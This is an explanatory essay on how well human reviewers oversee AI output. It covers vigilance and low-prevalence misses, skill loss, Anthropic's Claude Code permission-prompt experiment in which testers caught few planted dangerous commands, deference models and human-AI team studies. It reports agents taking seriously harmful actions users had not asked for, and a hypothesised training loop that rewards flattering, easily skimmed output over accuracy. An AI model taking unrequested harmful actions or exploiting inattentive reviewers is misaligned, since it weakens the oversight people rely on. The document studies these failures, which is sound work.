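Giving up a search early cannot fully explain why people miss rare items. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who monitored a continuously changing display, so no single search ever ended. They attribute the misses to a higher threshold for reacting to an item. Making reviewers spend longer on each output may therefore solve only part of the problem.

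*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, but this also increased false alarms.

Fewer errors can escape review even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 35 targets per 1,000 images when targets were common and 3 per 1,000 when they were rare. By the same arithmetic, if an AI made one-fiftieth as many errors, far fewer would remain after review. But an organisation could overestimate how much review protects it if it assumes that a reviewer who once caught 93% of errors still does.

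The effect also depends on whether people get feedback. Someone who receives feedback after every case sees a long run of correct "nothing there" answers and becomes reluctant to object. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people who got no feedback showed no such reluctance. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people began to apply the rare category more widely, which for a reviewer would mean more false objections as the AI improves. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn whether each decision was right, so this reluctance may not carry over fully to them. But they do notice when nothing seems to go wrong after an approval, and that may act as weak feedback.

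### Loss of skill

Reviewers who check less also get less practice. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, and that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. An experienced operator who has only watched a machine for years may in effect be inexperienced again, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment. Failures also tend to require unusual actions, so an operator who has had little practice then needs more skill than normal.

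Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of people monitoring automated plants would never acquire the skills their predecessors had gained by running the plants by hand. The same could happen in radiology or programming if newcomers review AI output before they have learned to do the work themselves.

In the simple effort model, lost skill can make a temporary lapse in checking permanent. Suppose checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above 2.5%, so a reviewer stops checking an AI that is wrong 2.4% of the time. Without practice, the share of errors the reviewer would catch falls from 80% to 40%, which raises the threshold to 5%. If an update then raises the AI's error rate to 4%, the reviewer has no reason to start checking again, and 40 errors per 1,000 outputs escape. With the original skill, the reviewer would have had reason to check and would have missed only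 8.

How quickly reviewers lose skill in practice is much less clear. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link prolonged AI use to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance, along with one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing with AI differs from reviewing its work, and some of their other evidence is developers' own accounts. One study they cite looked directly at how experienced developers oversee coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts could let errors through, but they may reflect a wish to save time rather than a loss of ability.

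One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons to expect slow adaptation, but we would have to measure the same reviewers over months or years to establish whether they adapt.

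Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove of their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The AI would then seem more reliable without being more accurate, and careful review would become even harder. This loop is a hypothesis, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users already prefer models that flatter them.

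### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands measured more directly what reviewers catch. Its 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the automated classifier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and approving a planted command did no damage because the experiment changed only the displayed text.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands in total, so the testers caught about 5% of its misses. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was about 0.09, low enough to satisfy most supporters of a second check, but the testers caught too few commands to add much.

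The experiment doesn't show why so many testers missed the dangerous command. To separate fatigue and trust in the agent from the effect of the test environment, Anthropic would have needed comparison groups, such as testers whose agent had made visible mistakes earlier in the session. The fall in the catch rate over a session is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who had already answered fifty prompts when they saw the command may have clicked quickly from the start.

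Data from real use are consistent with this view. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

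According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or turned off the prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see.

The effort model helps identify when users are right to approve almost everything because almost everything is harmless. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, and that a careful reader catches 80% of dangerous commands. Reading 1,000 prompts takes about 2.8 hours and prevents 0.8 dangerous actions on average, so it is worth the time only if a dangerous action does more harm than losing about 3.5 hours of work. Reading every prompt is probably not worthwhile for a developer whose agent can at worst overwrite a scratch file, but one whose agent can delete a company's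 production database should read them all or find a better safeguard.

The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that users are choosing what to check carefully rather than simply becoming inattentive. A plan covers many actions, so reading it is more likely to be worth the effort. Anthropic likewise recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Harmless requests can explain the 97% approval rate, but not why testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Skipping most prompts may be sensible for an individual developer. But if a company relies on those prompts to stop a rare disaster and its developers behave like the testers, they will stop about one dangerous command in seven.

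## The case that deferring to the AI is often right

Accepting an AI's answer saves effort, but a better reason to accept it is that the AI may be more likely to be right than the person checking it. If so, a reviewer who defers when the two disagree will make fewer mistakes than one who doesn't. People who hold this view want calibrated reliance rather than blanket acceptance, and they think that urging reviewers to resist the AI can make decisions worse.

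### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

Suppose that every case has two equally likely answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

AI right and reviewer wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

AI wrong and reviewer right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The reviewer and the AI disagree on 34% of cases, and the AI is right in 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79%, of those. A reviewer who always keeps their own answer is right 70% of the time. Tossing a coin over each disagreement raises that to 80%, and always following the AI raises it to 90%. The case for deferring is stronger when the two share errors. At an error correlation of 0.3, the AI is right in 89% of disagreements, because the reviewer is also wrong on many of the cases that the AI gets wrong.

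The reviewer can improve on the AI only by knowing when to override it. On a case where the reviewer is 95% reliable, the AI is right in only 32% of disagreements (0.045 ÷ 0.14), so the reviewer should keep their own answer. Suppose the reviewer is that reliable on a fifth of all cases, knows which ones they are, and follows the AI on the rest. Accuracy then rises from 90% to 91%, because in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 19 of the AI's errors and introduces 9 new ones. But if the reviewer is just as confident and right on only 80% of those cases, accuracy falls to 88%, which is worse than following the AI throughout.

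How often the AI is right in a disagreement also depends on which of the two flagged the item. If only 5% of items are faulty and the other figures stay the same, the AI is still right in 79% of all disagreements. But it is right only 17% of the time when it flags an item that the reviewer thinks is fine, compared with 99% when it passes an item that the reviewer thinks is faulty.

### How far an alarm should move the reviewer

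Engineers worked on this problem long before language models, because operators in factories, cockpits and power plants rely on automatic alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the operator and the alarm as two detectors that receive noisy, partly overlapping information about the same process. The operator makes the final decision after learning whether the alarm has sounded. An alarm is evidence of a fault, so the operator's criterion for acting should be lower after an alarm and higher after silence.

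Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work out how large the shift should be. With ln for the natural logarithm, their rule comes to

best criterion after an alarm = ln(C × O × F ÷ H) ÷ operator's sensitivity

C is the harm from a false objection divided by the harm from a missed fault, O is the odds against a fault, F is the alarm's false-alarm rate, and H is its catch rate. When the alarm doesn't sound, (1 − F) ÷ (1 − H) replaces F ÷ H.

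In their example, the operator and the alarm each have a sensitivity of 1, and a missed fault is twice as bad as a false objection. The operator should use a criterion of −0.69 when working alone, −1.32 when the alarm sounds, and 0.31 when it stays silent. With the alarm, the operator will object to 97% of the faults that set it off and 57% of those that do not. Overall, the operator catches about 88% of faults with or without the alarm, but the alarm cuts the rate of false objections from 58% to 45%.

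The ideal operator therefore defers partly to the alarm, and defers more when the alarm is better. When the operator and the alarm are equally good, the pair can reach a sensitivity of about 1.3. When the alarm has a sensitivity of 2 and the operator 1, the pair can reach at most 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. For the AI that is 90% accurate and the reviewer who is 70% accurate, the same method gives a best accuracy of about 90.2%, with the reviewer overriding the AI on roughly one case in a hundred. The reviewer in the earlier example reached 91% only because of special knowledge of a fifth of the cases. These figures assume that the two detectors' information does not overlap, which Meyer and Kuchar think overstates how well the pair can do.

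People rarely use alarms this well. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants adjusted their criterion in the right direction but usually not far enough. They gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones, and some kept responding to warnings unrelated to the state of the system. The aids were simple signals such as coloured lights, and a fluent written answer may well influence people more.

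Designers usually choose the threshold that gives an alarm the best results by itself, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best threshold for the alarm and the operator together. For example, a reviewer might have 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and time to examine 100 alarms properly. If the alarm flags all 10 errors and 790 correct outputs, the reviewer can examine only an eighth of the alarms and will find one or two errors. If a less sensitive setting flags 8 of the errors and 50 correct outputs, the reviewer can examine every alarm and find all 8. Permission prompts for coding agents resemble the more sensitive setting when they appear before nearly every command.

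*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gives some idea of how false alarms burden reviewers. Participants sorted simulated computer-security alarms into true and false ones. When 86% of the alarms were false, the median participant took 40% longer than when 50% were, and the share of alarms judged true that really were true was 47% lower. Part of that drop occurred because fewer of the alarms were true to begin with, but the extra time was a real loss.

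Accepting more false alarms can sometimes improve performance, though. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while watching for other aircraft. The pilots did better on both tasks with an alarm that gave four false alerts for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. When an alarm often misses things, pilots have to keep watching the display themselves. The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the reviewer is and how much each interruption disrupts their work.

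### Whether people and AI do better together

If people combined AI advice with their own knowledge correctly, they would do at least as well as either they or the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups' performance in standard deviations). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

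| Experiments | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

Reviewing AI output usually means choosing between options, and the AI is increasingly better at this than the reviewer. Both facts suggest that a reviewer working with the AI will do worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same set-up with pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.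 If so, the reviewers who would gain most from deferring to the AI are also the worst at judging when to defer.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022–23. Newer evidence suggests that the loss persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks on their work were small. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

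Laboratory experiments may understate how well people can use AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task, and a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials without practice. The difference between the human–AI team and the better of the human or AI alone was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback. Still, people cannot be expected to rely on an AI in proportion to its accuracy if they never find out when it was right.

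Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with an AI system when they gave the first opinion, and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to establish that it was better than the assisted clinicians. Joint work did better in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), where people using the language model GPT-4o outperformed the model alone. The paper attributes more of the gain to people who questioned the model and checked for errors than to those who passively adopted its answers.

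### Radiologists who underused a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to find out what people do wrong with good advice, which an average cannot show. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Their answers were compared with those of five experienced chest specialists. Most of the radiologists saw different patients in each setup, but 68 read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI, which showed how its estimate changed an individual's judgment.

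The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did move toward the AI, and the gap between their estimates and its own shrank by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

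Agarwal and colleagues described how the radiologists combined the two sources with a simple model. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the condition is present, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale:

final log-odds = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own log-odds

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.87 for their own, so they gave the AI far too little weight. This resembles algorithm aversion, although only 16% of those surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate.

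The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, when both came largely from the same X-ray. This mistake can explain why the AI's help sometimes did harm. Underweighting alone would have left them no worse off, because they would still have moved in the right direction, only not far enough. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts one patient's probability at 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has seen the same shadow on the X-ray and already thinks the probability is 50% may have reason to lower that estimate, because the AI rated the shadow as less suspicious. A radiologist who counts the AI's 30% as new evidence would instead raise the estimate, to about 59% with the weights from the experiment.

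The model that included this mistake fitted the data best, and it was the only one of the three tested that reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. However, the researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

They then calculated who should read each case. Because the radiologists used the AI poorly and read no faster with it, the best arrangement sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For one common finding, the AI should read almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Deferring to the AI was right only where it was confident, since the radiologists were better on the other cases. The AI dates from 2019, and a stronger one would presumably be assigned more of the cases.

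### Law students checking debt claims

People can use AI advice well when it is easy to check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied cases in which a court rules for a debt collector because the person sued never responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. In an audit of 188 cases the court had granted, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

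The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied and cites the relevant passages in the filings. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student trained for 80 minutes, then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

Averaged over seven requirements, unaided students were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. The assisted students also worked 26% faster. Copying every recommendation would have produced about 4.3 points of the 5.3-point gain in accuracy. But the assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they avoided more errors by accepting good recommendations than they made by accepting bad ones. In an experiment with data analysts, those with AI help also produced fewer flawed analyses.

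The citations probably explain much of this. Finding a date in some 55 pages of filings takes time, but checking a quoted date takes seconds, so careful review takes little effort. The improvement was less certain for the defects themselves, which were rare. Assisted students caught 17 of 18 inconsistencies in the amounts claimed, while unaided students caught 11. Of the 19 defects concerning the debtor's address, assisted students caught 12 and unaided students caught 13. Assisted students beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but by margins too small to rule out chance.

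The students were also new to the work and used the assistant for a single session. It made mistakes fairly often, in about 7% of its recommendations, and the students had not seen months of correct answers that could make them complacent. The experiment shows that people can defer to an assistant and still check its work, at least over a short period.

### The reviewer who always agrees

This view is hardest to defend when a reviewer follows the AI every time. The table compares three ways of reviewing 1,000 cases, using the earlier example of an AI that is right on 90% of cases and a reviewer who is right on 70%.

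| What the reviewer does | Correct verdicts | AI errors caught (of 100) | Correct AI answers rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows their own judgment | 700 | 70 | 270 |
| Overrides only on the fifth of cases they know best | 910 | 19 | 9 |

The reviewer who always agrees with the AI is right far more often than the one who never defers, but catches none of the AI's errors. If only accuracy matters, always agreeing is better. But once a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer (270 ÷ 70 = 3.9), the reviewer who never defers is more useful, despite being wrong 30% of the time. Many safety checks easily meet that condition, especially if an objection only sends the case for a second look.

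A reviewer who always agrees with the AI also gives no warning if the AI gets worse. Suppose an update reduces the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%. This reviewer's accuracy falls by the same amount, but the agreement rate stays at 100%. If the reviewer made independent judgments, the disagreement rate would rise from 34% to 46%, and someone would probably notice.

Combining opinions brings no benefit either if one merely repeats another. Zöller and colleagues tested mixed groups of physicians and language models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains that these groups did well because the physicians and models made different errors, which cancelled out. If the physicians had copied a model's diagnoses, they would have added nothing to them.

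Supporters of deference can reasonably reply that a reviewer who always defers should not be there at all. If the AI is reliably better on some class of cases, an organisation can let it decide them alone, test it on samples, and move reviewers to cases where they know something the AI does not. That would save money and make it clear that nobody checks the routine decisions. An organisation that keeps the reviewer and treats each approval as a second opinion is counting the AI's opinion twice.

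## The case for judging the whole team instead of the single reviewer

Arguments about second checks, complacency and deference mostly concern one person reviewing one AI's answer. But in many organisations, an output passes through several people, forms and computer systems before it takes effect. Researchers on team cognition argue that the final verdict in such cases depends on what each person knows about the others' work and what they tell one another. Several careful reviewers can approve a bad output if each believes someone else has checked the doubtful part.

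### A wrong dose that three people approve

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the list of medicines that patients take home. A ward doctor reviews each draft, a pharmacist checks the doses, and a senior doctor approves the list. One patient's kidneys have worsened since admission, so the patient needs half the usual dose of a drug. The AI uses the kidney test from the day of admission, prints the result without a date, and proposes the full dose.

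The ward doctor saw a newer result than the printed one that morning but leaves doses to the pharmacist. The pharmacist assumes that the ward doctor has confirmed the printed result and correctly works out the dose from it. The senior doctor sees their two signatures and signs too.

Testing each person's skills would reveal nothing wrong. Any of them might spot an outdated result 70% of the time if assigned to look for one, but they catch none because each thinks it is someone else's job. Even if the hospital retrained or replaced any of the three, the next outdated result might still get through.

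### Where five theories place the failure

Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse developed the theory of shared mental models in the early 1990s. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works and what will happen next. Team members share one when they have compatible ideas about the task, such as its goals and procedures, and about the team, such as who does what. Researchers typically measure this by asking members separately to rate how closely pairs of tasks or concepts are related, then comparing the ratings. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee for the Air Force Research Laboratory, notes that a team's performance depends on how accurate these models are as well as how similar. If all three hospital staff wrongly believed that the AI always used the latest test, their models would match but the dose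 would still be wrong.

Members of a team also need to know different things. Daniel Wegner's theory of transactive memory began with close pairs, such as couples. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) explains that each partner learns who knows what, without having to remember all of it. Questionnaires of transactive memory usually measure whether members have specialised knowledge, trust one another's knowledge, and combine it smoothly.

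In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), Nancy Cooke and her colleagues argue that team cognition is an activity, that it depends on its context, and that researchers should measure it at the level of the team. They therefore record who tells what to whom, and when, while the team is working.

Edwin Hutchins, who researched navigation on ships and in cockpits, studied instruments and documents along with the people using them. In his theory of distributed cognition, a crew's remembering and calculating happen partly in its charts, dials and checklists. Researchers using this approach observe the work and follow a piece of information as it moves from one person or object to the next.

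Erik Hollnagel and David Woods also treat people and machines as a single "joint cognitive system". They mainly study whether the system stays in control when conditions change, so a natural test is to disturb it and watch how it recovers.

The table applies each theory to the wrong dose.

| Theory | What went wrong | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models | The three had different ideas of what each signature covered | Ask each of them separately who confirms that test results are current |
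| Transactive memory | The pharmacist did not know that the ward doctor had a newer result | Ask each of them where they would go for the latest result |
| Interactive team cognition | The ward doctor did not pass the result on, and the pharmacist did not ask | Go through the messages they exchanged before the dose check |
| Distributed cognition | The result lost its date between the laboratory record and the draft | Follow one result through every screen and form |
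| Joint cognitive systems | Nothing halted the discharge when the patient's condition changed | Plant an outdated result in a practice case and time the response |

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and printing the date beside the result is probably the cheapest. But all five fit the same accident after the fact, so they do little to help the hospital predict the next one. The National Academies committee found that no existing model of human–AI teams could show how much each feature of a team matters. The hospital would have to try the remedies and count the errors that still get through.

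### Shared knowledge or interaction

Researchers disagree mainly about where team cognition lies. Theories of shared mental models and transactive memory place it in what the members know, so researchers can question members one at a time and compare their answers. Cooke and her colleagues place it in the members' interactions, which individual interviews would miss. An organisation that accepts the first account will invest in training and shared documents, while one that accepts the second will rehearse handovers and monitor communication.

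The National Academies committee describes an experiment that favours the second account. Three-member teams controlled a remotely piloted aircraft, and in some teams a computer program filled one of the roles. The program could exchange messages with its human teammates in simple language, but it did not anticipate what they would need, so they had to ask for information, which delayed their work on targets. They also picked up the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. A supporter of shared mental models could reply that the program lacked a good model of its teammates, which is a gap in knowledge.

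Experimenters can separate knowledge from discussion more cleanly with a "hidden profile" task. They give each member of a group different facts, so the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay and colleagues gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups, who had to choose a city for a sporting event. When a language model moderated the discussion, groups shared more information, mainly because the least active members participated more. Their decisions did not clearly improve, and human moderators did not improve them either.

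A later experiment did find better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every member had four facts that the whole group shared and two that nobody else had. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat and sometimes intervened to summarise it, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early favourite. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings.

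| Help from the language model | Groups that all chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

The groups with private messages did better, though it wasn't clear that they shared more of the facts that mattered. Together with the earlier experiment, this suggests that groups must not only share information but also use it well.

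However, a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote, whether or not it was for the best candidate, were more than four times as high with the model's help. Some of the improvement may therefore come from groups in which two members would have been right anyway and the third joined them. In oversight, that extra agreement could be harmful, because a lone objector may be the only person who has noticed the error.

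Observations of working teams also suggest that shared files are not enough. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific team that kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a store that both people and AI agents could read. When members handed over analyses that an agent had written, the next person could see what the agent had done but often not why. The team did better when an agent asked structured questions that everyone answered together. Three people gave three different answers to one of these questions, and they had not realised that they disagreed. Lindley and colleagues present these case studies as illustrations of their theory.

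### What happens when an AI joins the team

An AI can change what team members know about one another. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) argues that software developers who ask an AI instead of a colleague may gradually lose track of who knows what. In the hospital, a pharmacist who used to phone the ward about test results might stop once the results appear in the draft.

Good teams may avoid this problem. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses working with an AI in a simulation. Among the better-performing teams, but not the others, those that consulted the AI more also proposed more new explanations and spoke up more. But teams chose how much to consult the AI, so discussing the case well could also have led them to think of more questions for it.

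An AI also affects how people talk to each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which an AI influenced people's shared language, attention and mental models, even when they did not trust it. In one, people answered customer complaints with either an empathetic or a formal version of ChatGPT, and traces of its language appeared in their later conversations with an interviewer. In the other, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. Reviewers whose mental models match may therefore have adopted the AI's way of describing the case, so a high similarity score is weak evidence of good oversight.

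#### An AI with a vote

In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave an AI the same vote as a person. Twenty English teachers in China worked in ten pairs, each joined by the AI, to rank three school essays. The three members of each team ranked the essays separately, discussed them and then voted. A trained model produced the AI's scores, and a hidden researcher chose its questions and replies from a script.

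Nine of the ten committees ended with the ranking the AI first proposed. Of the 11 teachers who started with a different ranking, 7 switched to the AI's.

The AI's influence may be weaker than it looks, because the AI usually had a majority before the discussion began. In seven committees, one of the two teachers already agreed with it, and the totals suggest that both did in an eighth. In one of the remaining two, both teachers adopted the AI's ranking. In the other, they persuaded the AI to change its ranking, which its rules allowed when it was unsure and both teachers disagreed with it.

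Teachers who changed their minds often credited their colleague's arguments rather than the AI's. But one began to doubt her ranking only when she saw that the AI agreed with her colleague. An experiment with one teacher and one AI could not have detected that effect. However, Zheng and colleagues ran no committees without the AI, and the essays had no single correct ranking, so we can't tell whether the AI made the verdicts better or worse.

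#### Searching less attentively after a robot

Social loafing is people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when a colleague is already doing the job well. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people also do this when they work with machines. They asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects.

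Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone. Yet both groups searched for about as long, uncovered about as much of each board, and reported similar effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the boards without taking in as much. An organisation that monitored only time spent or pages opened would miss this problem.

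Judged as a team, a student and the robot did far better than a student alone, even though the student searched less attentively with the robot. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed about 19. The robot marked 91, and if its partners left those marks in place, each pair missed only about 1.7. The pairs would have missed about 0.8 if the partners had searched as well as the students who worked alone, so reduced attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

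The evidence for reduced attention is modest. The difference passes the usual statistical threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the robot could not improve people's searching. The experiment also cannot distinguish social loafing from ordinary complacency, because the students had watched the robot work perfectly for most of the session. Researchers would need another group that saw the same marks but did not think of the robot as a partner to tell the two apart.

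#### Who feels responsible

Sharing a task with an AI does not always make people feel less responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people considered a bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the description did not say who was at fault. Participants gave the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI, even when they imagined being that person themselves, probably because they saw the AI as having less freedom to act.

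These results count against the idea that people will simply blame the machine. But the participants were judging an imaginary mistake after it had happened, and feeling responsible may not make anyone more careful beforehand. The students who worked with the robot also said they felt responsible but still found fewer defects.

### Teammate or tool

Critics object to calling an AI a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word leads people to expect abilities that designers cannot deliver, and he prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear people are in control. For oversight, the worry is that reviewers will trust an AI as they would a colleague. The pharmacist might reasonably expect a human colleague to mention an old test result, but an AI may not. According to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, people also tend to keep their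 exchanges with an AI short and focused on the task, so information it has may never come up unless someone asks for it.

The National Academies committee considered Shneiderman's objection and kept the word "team". It defines a team as members with different roles who need one another's work to reach a common goal. Military teams already include dogs and sea mammals, and nobody assumes that the animals have human abilities or equal authority. The committee also says that people should stay in charge and advises against giving AI systems humanlike features. Its main practical argument is that more capable systems need more coordination, which designers may neglect if they think of the AI as a tool.

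The committee's definition is sensible, but users may not have it in mind when they hear the word "teammate". The committee accepted that the AI of the time fell well short of being an effective teammate. *When robots reshape teams* (2026) reports that teams with autonomous machines have consistently processed information less efficiently and performed worse than all-human teams, although much of that research predates current language models. Most of the teachers in the essay experiment were glad to have the AI on their committee, but 11 of the 20 preferred it to work as an assistant. None of these experiments compared people who called a system a teammate with people who called the same system a tool, so we don't know how the word affects their checking.

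An organisation can judge the whole team without settling this dispute. Hutchins counted charts and dials as part of a crew's thinking without calling them crew members. The hospital could likewise call its AI a drafting tool, tell staff never to assume it will mention a problem, and still test the AI and all three reviewers together on cases with planted errors. It would also need to record what each person saw and did, because a team's catch rate does not show whose check failed or what to change.

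## Does seeing the AI's answer change what a reviewer finds?

Reviewers usually read the AI's answer before they look at the evidence, and the four views of human review differ on what that does. The argument for a second check depends on reviewers searching as they would without the AI. If they don't, they will miss errors they could have caught alone. Pessimists expect reviewers to search less. Supporters of deference also expect the search to change, but they are less concerned because an accurate AI will more often steer a reviewer towards the right answer than away from it. Researchers on team cognition would add that if everyone reads the same answer first, it can push the whole team in the same direction.

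### How anchoring works

A first answer can influence a later judgment in several ways. Suppose a teacher marks an essay after reading that an AI gave it 80 out of 100.

The teacher may search selectively for whatever earned the 80, noticing the good vocabulary but skimming the paragraph where the argument breaks down. The teacher would then have taken in a biased sample of the evidence, even though all of it was on the page.

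Adjustment may also stop too soon. Suppose the teacher would consider any mark between 58 and 72 reasonable. Starting from the AI's mark of 80, the teacher moves down and stops at 72, the first mark that seems reasonable. If the AI had given 50, the same teacher would have moved up and stopped at 58. A 30-mark difference between the AI's marks leads to a 14-mark difference between the teacher's, even though the teacher knows the same things about the essay in both cases.

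The AI's answer can also shift the teacher's marking standard. After seeing the AI give an ordinary essay an 80, the teacher may start to think ordinary work deserves an 80 and mark the next essays too high, even if the AI has not marked them.

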